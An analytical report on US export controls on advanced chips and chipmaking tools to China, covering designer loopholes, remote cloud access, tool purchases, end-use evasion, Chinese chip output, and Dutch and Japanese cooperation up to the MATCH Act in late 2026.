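The House committee called the size exception a fundamental flaw, because a Chinese designer could stay under the transistor limit and still exceed the limits on performance. A chip as efficient as the A100, which has about 54 billion transistors, could do this with 30 billion. Its TPP would be about 2,800 and its density about 6.0, well inside the range that needs a licence. Shipping it to China without a licence would still be illegal, but the manufacturer would no longer have to assume that the chip needed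 one, and would again depend on what the customer told it.

BIS moved slowly on the rest. In April 2026 it postponed a deadline in these provisions from 13 April to a later date (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the size exception for designers based in China or owned by Chinese companies, among others, so BIS generally has to have cleared the designer. According to the National Law Review (2026), advanced data-centre chips from a designer without this clearance now need a licence whatever their destination. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorised and need individual approval.

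A rule aimed at firms like Sophgo is also hurting Israeli companies, the kind of side effect that defenders of incremental tightening worry about. Even so, BIS could have required manufacturers to investigate their Chinese customers in 2022, since the ban on Huawei was already two years old and had been written to stop TSMC from supplying the company.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can often use one in another country over the internet. In December 2022 Rasser and Wolf pointed out that neither American nor allied controls prevented this, unless the provider knew that the customer was developing weapons of mass destruction. In May 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated the warning in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*. It cited a press report that one Chinese organisation was already using controlled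 chips through a cloud provider, and expected the practice to spread as the difference between Chinese and foreign chips grew.

Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad did spread. According to the House committee, Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia. ByteDance reportedly arranged for Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani owned about $100 million of hardware before the deal. The B200 is a far better chip than the H200, and the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell it to China.

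Under the January 2026 rule, BIS still presumed it would deny a licence to sell H200s to a Chinese company for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the same company could rent better chips from a Malaysian firm. The committee described restrictions on this kind of access as "non-existent".

BIS now disputes that. In its November 2026 rule, it asserts that an older control on chips supplied "for" a Chinese company had always covered any data centre where such a company remotely used more than half the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS told companies that had read the control more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "contestable". Some of the largest rental deals were therefore either legal or violations that BIS left unpunished for years. Either way, companies and Congress had behaved as if the gap was open, and BIS had done little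 in public to correct them.

The rule released on 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. It controls the chips rather than renting itself. A licence is required to supply them to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and to those from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes.

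Twelve million TPP is a low limit for training AI, equal to about 760 H100s or, according to VOA, about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. ByteDance's reported Malaysian project would be more than a hundred times that limit.

The main terms of the licence requirement are these:

- BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, and no licence exceptions apply unless BIS says otherwise.
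- Data centres linked so that they share work count as one, so an operator cannot split a customer between connected sites to stay under the limit.
- The requirement also applies to chips already installed abroad, if the data centre later begins serving Chinese companies above the limit.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Access through an intermediary counts, for example where a company from another country rents the chips to train models for a Chinese one.
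- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which rank products or videos for users, is exempt if the company files a report with BIS.

A seller cannot claim ignorance, because it has to find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not say, the seller has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Under the limit as the law firms describe it, a Chinese company could apparently still rent up to 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected providers, although managing a large training run that way would be very difficult.

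Officials left this gap open knowingly, since Saif Khan had warned of it before he helped design the 2022 rule. They may have waited for a legal reason, because BIS has clear power over exports of goods, and a rented chip never reaches China. The House committee wanted Congress to settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January 2026. But BIS eventually relied on its existing power over what buyers do with American chips, which it already had in 2022. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the timing to the scandal over Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

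Waiting to control remote access probably did less lasting damage than waiting to control HBM. Huawei still has the memory it bought in 2024, and Chinese companies that bought H800s still have them. A company that rents chips in Malaysia keeps only the models it has already trained when the data centre cuts it off. So a control on remote access can be almost fully effective even four years late, if BIS refuses most of the licences. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, seemed to expect the control to work, saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

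## What did China buy while the tool rules were being widened?

China bought far more chipmaking equipment after October 2022 than before. The controls allowed most of these sales because, outside a short list of tools, they restricted sales based on who the buyer was and what it said it would make.

An AI chip that went through one of the other gaps adds a fixed amount of computing power, but a tool helps make new chips every month for as long as someone can supply its parts and repairs. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, which draws on a CSIS report, estimates that 50,000 wafers a month could yield 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a month, even if only 20 percent of the processors work. At that rate, a line handling 1,000 wafers a month could make about 96,000 chips a year if it had enough memory to go with them. That is nearly half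 of what American officials thought Huawei could make in 2025.

Many tools also serve both old and new processes. ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion lithography machine, is a normal purchase for a factory making 28 nm chips. A factory can use the same machine to make 7 nm chips by printing the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

By late 2025, the country-wide controls covered just over three dozen types of tool, all useful only for advanced production, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Making a chip takes more than a hundred pieces of equipment. BIS restricted node-agnostic tools, which can make both older and advanced chips, only for certain factories and companies.

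### Where the $38 billion went

In October 2025 the committee published the results of an 11-month investigation into five toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Together they sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. They earned $38 billion in China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent over the same period.

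The committee assumed that the figures the companies supplied were accurate. It combined financial years that end in different months, so the 2024 total does not match the calendar year exactly. It converted euros and yen at fixed rates, so exchange rates do not explain the increase. The total covers factories in China, probably including the large plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run there, but 69 percent of the money came from Chinese state-owned companies.

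ASML's sales changed the most. The table shows what percentage of the lithography machines it sold each year went to China.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26 | 45 | 70 |
| Dry (older) | 36 | 52 | 64 |
| All lithography | 29 | 44 | 59 |

These percentages are based on the number of machines. China's share of ASML's 2024 revenue was lower, at 36 percent, because ASML's most expensive machines went elsewhere. Chinese orders also closely tracked the rules. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them dropped to zero. Orders for the NXT:1980i, which needed a licence only for certain advanced factories, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

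American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to such companies more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion. The House Select Committee presents this as foreign firms gaining where American ones were held back, but only some of the foreign sales can have replaced American ones. ASML accounted for almost $3 billion, mostly from lithography machines, which no American company makes. Tokyo Electron's $1.2 billion is a better measure of how much was replaced, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms.

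Chinese companies bought much of this equipment before they needed it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers would soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. That suggests many of the machines had not yet been installed.

Gregory Allen's estimate that Chinese factories had bought three to five years' worth of equipment looks high for the industry as a whole. Chinese factories spent about $15 billion more with the five toolmakers in 2024 than in 2022. Even if they had also spent $15 billion more in 2023, the extra over both years would equal about 16 months of purchases at the 2022 rate. The estimate could be right for particular companies or for the tools they most feared losing. It could also be right overall, because Chinese firms were buying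 ahead before the October rule, which probably inflated the 2022 figure.

In early 2026 SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but had not yet been able to buy the supporting equipment. Some of its machines might therefore not form production lines that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. This shortage supports the argument for restricting many tools together, because a chipmaker can't use the tools it has stockpiled without the ones it lacks. The shortage also shows that the incremental controls were having some effect.

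### Relying on what buyers said

An end-use control works only if the seller or the government can find out what a factory makes. Several Chinese companies got around such controls.

The simplest way to buy the tools was to promise to make older chips. Wccftech reports that industry sources told CSIS that SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had legally bought the etching, deposition and inspection equipment that SMIC needed. No country-wide control covered the equipment, and SiEn and Pensun assured American suppliers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm.

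Factories can also share work. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips. SMIC says the other runs only older processes, so that building could import most tools freely. The analysts infer from the layout that the two share equipment, but they do not document what crosses the track. Still, the arrangement weakens Saif Khan's 2021 argument that companies would rarely move tools from older factories to advanced ones, because the wafers can travel to the tools instead.

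Huawei built a network of factories that the Entity List did not fully cover. Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. One unlisted firm, Pengjin, was building its factory across the street from Pengxinwei (PXW), a listed maker of advanced chips.

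As Washington listed more of these companies, Lam Research's sales to listed companies fell and new buyers took their place. In 2023, 29 percent of Lam's revenue in China came from companies already on a US restricted list, and about 10 percent came from companies that Washington restricted later, by February 2025. In 2024 the first share fell to 7 percent and the second rose to about 52 percent. The House Select Committee thinks Lam may have redirected sales from one group to the other, though it does not allege that any sale was illegal.

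Sometimes BIS knew who the buyer was and approved the sale. When it put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Because node-agnostic tools are also useful for older chips, few could meet that test. The committee obtained two toolmakers' records of licence applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and late 2024. BIS approved 149 of the 262 applications and refused 27. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The approved equipment was very likely not the most advanced, but some of it may have been node-agnostic.

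The 2023 BIS rules also helped CXMT, the memory maker that relabelled its process to escape the 2022 limit. According to Patel and colleagues, the rules introduced a new way of calculating half-pitch, under which CXMT's unchanged process was permitted again. They hint that lobbying by Applied Materials, which had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT, may have played a part, but they offer no direct evidence. In October 2025, a sister company in Beijing with the same ultimate owner as CXMT was on no restricted list, and all five toolmakers were selling to it.

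BIS could have dealt with some of these problems through better rules on affiliates, but not all, because neighbouring factories can cooperate without owning shares in each other, especially if the same government supports them. Patel and colleagues conclude that BIS should treat all Chinese factories as interchangeable and assume that it cannot control how a tool is used once the tool is in China. The evidence mostly supports this conclusion, and is the strongest reason to think that country-wide controls on node-agnostic tools would have worked better than adding companies to a list.

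### What the factories made

Estimates of SMIC's advanced production differ widely. In February 2026 Nikkei's sources put China's output of 7 and 5 nm chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, almost all of it presumably from SMIC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis' figures are for capacity, but this probably explains only part of the difference, because SMIC ran its factories as a whole at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

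Allen estimated SMIC's 7 nm output at the low tens of thousands of wafers in December 2024, so it may have doubled since then or hardly grown. Even the highest estimate is well short of the hundreds of thousands that SMIC once expected. Nikkei reported that Beijing now wants 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can reportedly make 7 nm chips too, but it will reach only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

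Industry insiders estimate that only about 40 percent of SMIC's chips are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told the newspaper that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It says the main limit for now is HBM rather than SMIC's factories.

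CXMT is trying to remove that limit. In late October 2026 it planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, within two months, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation. As of late November no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. In March Huawei began selling a card with HBM of its own design, but it has not said who makes the memory.

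CXMT has done much better with ordinary memory. Its share of the world's DRAM revenue rose from 5 to 9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of the year, after a loss in the same period of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT claims a half-pitch of 11.95 nm for its newest process. CXMT may not measure half-pitch as BIS does, but its process is clearly far more advanced than the 18 nm limit in the 2022 rule. The gap in the memory rules therefore let a company with little money and modest technology grow until it could pay for its own expansion, including a new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai.

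Chinese toolmakers' share of tool sales in China also rose, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate reported by the Hindustan Times. Some of that increase is probably due to earlier stockpiling, which had made foreign companies' sales in China unusually high. As Chinese factories use up their stocks and buy less from abroad, local firms' share rises even if they sell no more than before. The 2026 figure is therefore a poor measure of local firms' technical progress.

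Lithography is still China's main weakness. When the House committee reported in October 2025, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable immersion machine, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype. Beijing's 2015 plan had set 2025 as the target date for one.

### Older chips, earlier progress

Officials never meant to stop most of the $38 billion in purchases, so the total doesn't measure how much the controls failed. Successive administrations had allowed China to buy equipment for older chips, and the Biden administration kept that policy. CSIS concludes that the controls changed which tools China bought more than how many. Chinese companies bought fewer advanced tools and more tools for older processes, which they would probably have expanded anyway. China now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips.

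Nobody can divide the $38 billion total neatly between older and advanced production, because node-agnostic tools can do both. A factory that buys an NXT:1980i to make 28 nm chips could later use it for more advanced ones. The purchases most relevant to AI are therefore the immersion machines and the tools that went to Huawei's network and SMIC.

SMIC's technical progress also began before the country-wide controls. By July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights had found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, so no rule issued that October could have stopped SMIC from learning to make 7 nm chips. A broader rule could only have affected how many it made, how well it made them, and whether it reached the next generation. Huawei's 2023 phone shows that SMIC could make 7 nm chips in commercial quantities, a failure that more limits on tools might have prevented. People who cite the phone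 as proof that the 2022 rule let SMIC reach 7 nm overlook the earlier chip.

CSIS found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the United States began restricting tools, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. This does not fit the claim that the 2022 controls set off a boom in research spending. CSIS suggests two explanations for the slowdown. Chinese toolmakers may already have been spending almost as much as they could usefully absorb, while the 2022 and 2023 controls cut them off from American parts and expertise. Or Chinese factories may have bought so many foreign tools in advance that they temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones.

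If the second explanation is right, stockpiling helped chipmakers at the expense of Chinese toolmakers, which counts against the idea that gradual controls helped both. But the data exclude Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be among the most ambitious toolmakers.

CSIS still argues that "half measures" bring nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and few of its benefits. One drawback is the loss of American manufacturing. In 2021 the three largest American toolmakers sold China 1.6 times as much chipmaking equipment, by value, as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the companies were shipping more from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that the companies did this partly to take advantage of the gap in the rules for overseas plants, which a rule covering those plants from the start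 would have closed.

### Proposals to ban tools and parts

The House Select Committee wants a country-wide control, with a presumption of denial, on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers. Factories use this size, the largest, for all chips at 40 nm and below and for many older ones. This limit would be harder to design around than most technical limits, because a toolmaker can adjust a machine's performance to fall just under a threshold but cannot easily make it unable to hold the standard wafer. The committee would also extend the controls on node-agnostic tools, which cover only certain factories, to all of China, and restrict the parts and materials used to make tools and chips.

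Its reasons resemble Welch and Schneider's puzzle argument, but it adds that a full ban would leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer working factories where they can test their machines. Parts matter because toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, so a Chinese firm that copies a machine's design may still be unable to build it.

This would be a very broad control, far outside the "small yard" that Sullivan described. Patel and colleagues would let Western companies keep selling the simpler tools, which Chinese firms will soon make anyway, and restrict the harder ones jointly with allies. The two proposals may be closer in practice than they look, because the committee would allow licences where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in substantial quantity.

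Congress is considering a narrower version, the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. The bill would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also restrict equipment, parts and technical support for all factories and affiliates of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. Its supporters say this would stop the companies from buying tools for older factories and using them in advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). An early draft also banned sales of cryogenic etching tools across China, but lawmakers dropped that part.

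According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. They had first softened it by replacing an outright ban on foreign toolmakers servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get American permission.

Servicing matters more now than it would have in 2022. Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, according to one estimate cited by the Hindustan Times, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The estimate presumably covers only the immersion type, since ASML alone sold China nearly 250 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024. A ban on new sales would leave those machines running, so its effect on current production would depend on parts and repairs.

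Nobody knows how long the machines would last without their makers' support. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories, and that some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year if that support ends. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and would probably stay and do the same work for another employer. It expects more trouble with parts, such as the lasers that lithography machines use up, though a Beijing company might be able to supply some of those.

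The Hindustan Times opposes the bill. It warns that a ban would tighten the supply of 28 nm chips and cut the sales that pay for Western toolmakers' research. It also quotes a lithography specialist who thinks a servicing ban would hand ASML's machines to a Chinese rival, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. That risk is real, but Chinese companies have been able to take foreign tools apart for years and still have no proven immersion machine of their own.

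## Would the Netherlands and Japan have accepted a broader rule in 2022?

The Netherlands and Japan probably wouldn't have accepted a broader rule willingly, and almost certainly not by October 2022. Washington could have barred American companies from selling China many more types of chipmaking tool, but Dutch and Japanese companies could have kept selling theirs unless their own governments joined in or American law stopped them. Washington has since asked both governments for more controls several times and has threatened them at least once. Their responses are fairly good evidence of how they would have treated a broader rule.

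### What foreign toolmakers could replace

Backfill happens when foreign companies make the sales that American ones no longer can. Suppose China buys 100 machines of one type each year, 60 from an American company and 40 from a Japanese one. Washington bars the American sales, and the Japanese company can raise its output by 20 machines each year. China gets 60 machines in the first year, 80 in the second and 100 in the third. After three years, the control has kept 60 machines out of China, and the American company has lost 180 sales. If Japan had applied the same control from the start, China would have received none.

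Backfill was not an issue for advanced lithography because only ASML makes EUV machines, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion machines. Khan's proposed ban on immersion machines would have had almost no effect without Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or an American rule that covered exports from both countries.

Backfill by foreign rivals was a real danger for deposition and etching tools, where Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research. Rasser and Wolf expected foreign substitutes within months even for the American-only tools on the 2022 country-wide list. A longer list would have added tools that foreign rivals already sold and only needed to make more of. Per tool, it would have hurt American companies more and China less than the short list did.

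It is hard to say how much backfill took place. Tokyo Electron's $1.2 billion of sales in 2024 to companies on American restricted lists is a better measure than the rise in China's share of its sales, which reached 43 percent by late 2023, up from 24 percent a year earlier (Fortune 2023). Most of that growth came from Chinese demand for less advanced machines, and American toolmakers were also selling more in China at the time.

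### Talks before and after October 2022

The Dutch government had already given way once, in 2019, when it stopped ASML from sending EUV machines to China. It reportedly did so after the first Trump administration showed its leaders classified intelligence about the dangers, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study by Allen and Goldston (2025). The study also describes a Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020, which concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons.

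Part of the Dutch government had accepted the security argument two years before the American rule. But ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China, so withholding one cost it only future sales, whereas it was already selling immersion machines there.

Talks on a wider set of tools began in early 2021 and had produced no agreement by October 2022. An American official told Reuters that month that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

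After the rule came out, alarmed allies called the White House and the talks sped up, according to The Wire China. Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers in January 2023, and Sullivan met separately with his counterparts from the two countries. By the end of the month, both governments had agreed to follow the United States.

The agreement came less than four months after the rule, following nearly two years without one. That fits Estevez's idea of a down payment, but the three governments may have been close to a deal anyway, and the published American rule gave the other two something definite to match. Either way, Washington would have had to wait well beyond October for a joint announcement.

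Japan then went further than many people expected. In March 2023 it announced licence requirements for 23 types of tool for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and testing, affecting about ten companies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023). The American rule had listed only eleven types of tool country-wide, all for deposition.

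The Japanese list is the best evidence that allies could have accepted a longer list of tools if Washington had published one first. Comparing it with the American list slightly overstates how strict Japan was, because the 2022 rule also restricted every American item bound for an advanced Chinese factory.

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States all kept adding to the rules. Most of the dates below come from *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide by a Japanese seller of export-compliance software.

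| Date | Government | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for the 23 types of tool |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's NXT:2000 series and better immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Restricts two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i |
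| December 2024 | United States | Applies the foreign direct product rule to tools but exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds some measuring and inspection tools |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Adds more advanced tools |

Japan's first rule took effect nine and a half months after the American one, and the Dutch rule nearly eleven. Chinese companies used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that these imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase was ordinary growth, since Chinese factories were expanding production of older chips.

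A broader American rule would not have shortened this wait, and might have lengthened it by giving the three governments more tools to argue about. If Washington had delayed its own rule so that all three countries could start together, the joint rule could hardly have begun before September 2023, unless the allies had moved faster than they did with an American rule already in force. The delay would have given Chinese companies another eleven months to buy American tools as well.

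### What Dutch and Japanese law allowed

Unlike American officials, Dutch and Japanese officials mostly cannot write a control for a single country, company or kind of factory. European Union controls follow the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member agreement on exports of weapons and goods with military uses, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Members usually add items only once a year, and only if every member, including Russia, agrees. Adding an item can take three years. The arrangement's founding document also forbids controls directed against a particular state.

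| What the United States did in October 2022 | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tools for control | Can do so alone, on grounds of public security | Can do so alone, under a 1949 trade law |
| Aimed the controls at China | Applies its list to all destinations | Requires licences for all destinations |
| Restricted named companies | Has no such list; EU sanctions need every member's agreement | Has a list, but only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
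| Restricted goods for factories making advanced chips | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Restricted work by its own citizens in those factories | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Controlled goods made abroad with its technology | No equivalent | No equivalent |

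Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official and Rasser's co-author on the 2022 article, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that under the new agreement, Dutch and Japanese citizens could still work in advanced Chinese factories. He said neither government would restrict named companies the way the Entity List does, or control goods that help China build its own chipmaking tools. He complained that Dutch and Japanese companies could go on exporting goods and services that their American competitors could not.

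Japan also decided not to presume denial of licence applications, according to Reuters. A Dutch or Japanese licence requirement could therefore mean a delay and some paperwork for an export that the United States would have refused.

It is less clear whether the two countries restricted servicing. Allen and Goldston cite a report that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts for them. But in June 2026, ChinaTalk wrote that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service tools in Chinese factories, including tools that China could no longer buy and tools in factories known to make advanced chips. ChinaTalk's account is more recent, and ASML's forecasts of what a servicing ban would cost it imply that it still does a lot of this work.

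Even if the Netherlands and Japan had restricted the same tools as the United States, some would still have reached China from plants in other countries. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, a World Bank study found. Japan had no law covering goods that its companies made abroad. American toolmakers used their overseas plants in much the same way after 2022.

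Legal limits explain only part of the allies' caution. Allen and Goldston point out that both governments imposed their 2023 controls under laws they already had, so they could have acted sooner. They could also have read those laws more broadly. American officials restricted work in advanced Chinese factories by deciding that it "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Dutch and Japanese law already covered services for such weapons, but neither government adopted the American reading. Restricting named companies would have been harder for the Dutch and the EU, which had no equivalent of the Entity List and would have had to use sanctions.

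Allied governments also had to weigh China's reaction. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that cooperating with Washington "will not be without consequences". In 2024 China threatened to retaliate against Japan over further controls, according to Fortune (2024).

### Using American law on allied companies

The United States did not strictly need Dutch or Japanese permission to restrict their chipmaking tools. American law ordinarily covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, and the foreign direct product rule covers still more foreign products. Jordan Schneider argues that this option was available from the start. BIS had already used the rule against Huawei and on AI chips, so using it on tools would not have required a new legal idea.

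Estevez worried about losing room to negotiate, and Allen worried that allies might design out American parts. Both concerns are hard to test, but Washington tried something close to Schneider's option on a small scale.

In October 2023 BIS restricted two of ASML's older immersion machines, the 1970i and the 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian article based on Reuters, describes what followed. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences in both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of both machines and used American wording in the relevant parts of its own rule. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had done it "for reasons of security".

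The Dutch objected to the restriction but adopted it themselves within a year. One obvious motive was to have ASML apply to The Hague instead of Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* gives the same purpose for a similar Dutch rule that followed a few months later and took effect in April 2025. This suggests that an American rule on allied tools in 2022 might also have led to a Dutch one. But the 1980i control was mild, since Chinese orders for the machine kept rising, and a ban on every immersion machine would have cost ASML far more.

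Washington made a larger threat in July 2024, when it told allied governments it might extend the foreign direct product rule if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept supplying China. Tokyo Electron's share price fell nearly 7.5 percent. Japan and the Netherlands pushed back, and Washington left their companies out of the next round of controls, according to TIMEWELL, Hamamoto's company.

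Fortune reported in early September that Washington was holding two sets of talks with the allies, one about servicing restricted machines already in China and the other about matching new American limits on HBM and tools. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Wire China that Commerce Secretary Raimondo was "very willing to pressure them, threaten them". The Dutch and Japanese tightened their controls, but by less than Washington wanted.

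The December 2024 rule carried out the threat against other countries. It covered certain foreign-made tools if they contained any American chip, and BIS counted any chip made on American machines as American, which includes nearly every chip. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries, saying their governments could control the key tools themselves. South Korea got no exemption, so its toolmakers and HBM producers came under the rule even when they exported from South Korea.

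Allen's warning about redesign applies less to a rule written this way. A toolmaker could replace American motors or lasers with Japanese or German ones, but it could not build a modern machine without chips. But a wider American claim depends more on foreign companies and courts accepting that a Dutch machine is subject to American law because it contains a chip made in Taiwan. In 2022 Washington was also working with the same governments on controls against Russia.

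Japan would probably have given in. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that his government's view of the 2023 controls was "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States". The Dutch record on the 1980i is similar. Neither government would have freely agreed to a broad American rule on its companies' tools in October 2022, but both would probably have tolerated it, and perhaps written their own version to regain control of licensing.

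Limits on servicing would have been the hardest part to force on the two countries. The foreign direct product rule covers goods, software and technology, so it could have cut off spare parts and updates, but it is less clear that the rule could have stopped a Dutch engineer already in Shanghai from repairing a machine.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may now write into law the threat that the Biden administration made in 2024 and did not carry out against Japan or the Netherlands. The MATCH Act, the bill that would ban sales of immersion machines to China, is short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Hamamoto describes how it would work:

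1. The Commerce and State departments identify "chokepoint" tools, which China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
2. They ask allies that make such tools to control them for the whole of China, and to require licences for sales to those factories and for servicing there.
3. If an ally has not done this by the deadline, Commerce extends American jurisdiction to tools and parts from that country.
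4. When the ally adopts equivalent controls, Commerce can lift the American ones.

The office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's main sponsors, says Commerce would act alone if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" in time. The House version defines servicing broadly enough to include training, remote diagnosis and software updates, so a toolmaker could not avoid the controls by keeping its engineers at home. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the country-wide controls. The law would expire after five years.

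The Senate and House versions set different deadlines for allies. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress gives them 150 days from enactment and requires Commerce to apply country-wide controls to American-made tools by the same date. Officials could extend the allies' deadline by up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The House committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allows 240 days, with a possible extension of up to 60. European news reports still mention 150 days, while the Hindustan Times reports eight months, which matches the House version. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December 2026.

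In 2023, after an agreement had been reached, Japan needed nearly six months to bring its rule into force and the Netherlands needed seven. The deadlines in Congress have to cover the negotiations as well. At the 2023 pace, the allies would miss the Senate's 150-day deadline even if they agreed at once, and they could meet the House's only if they agreed within about a month.

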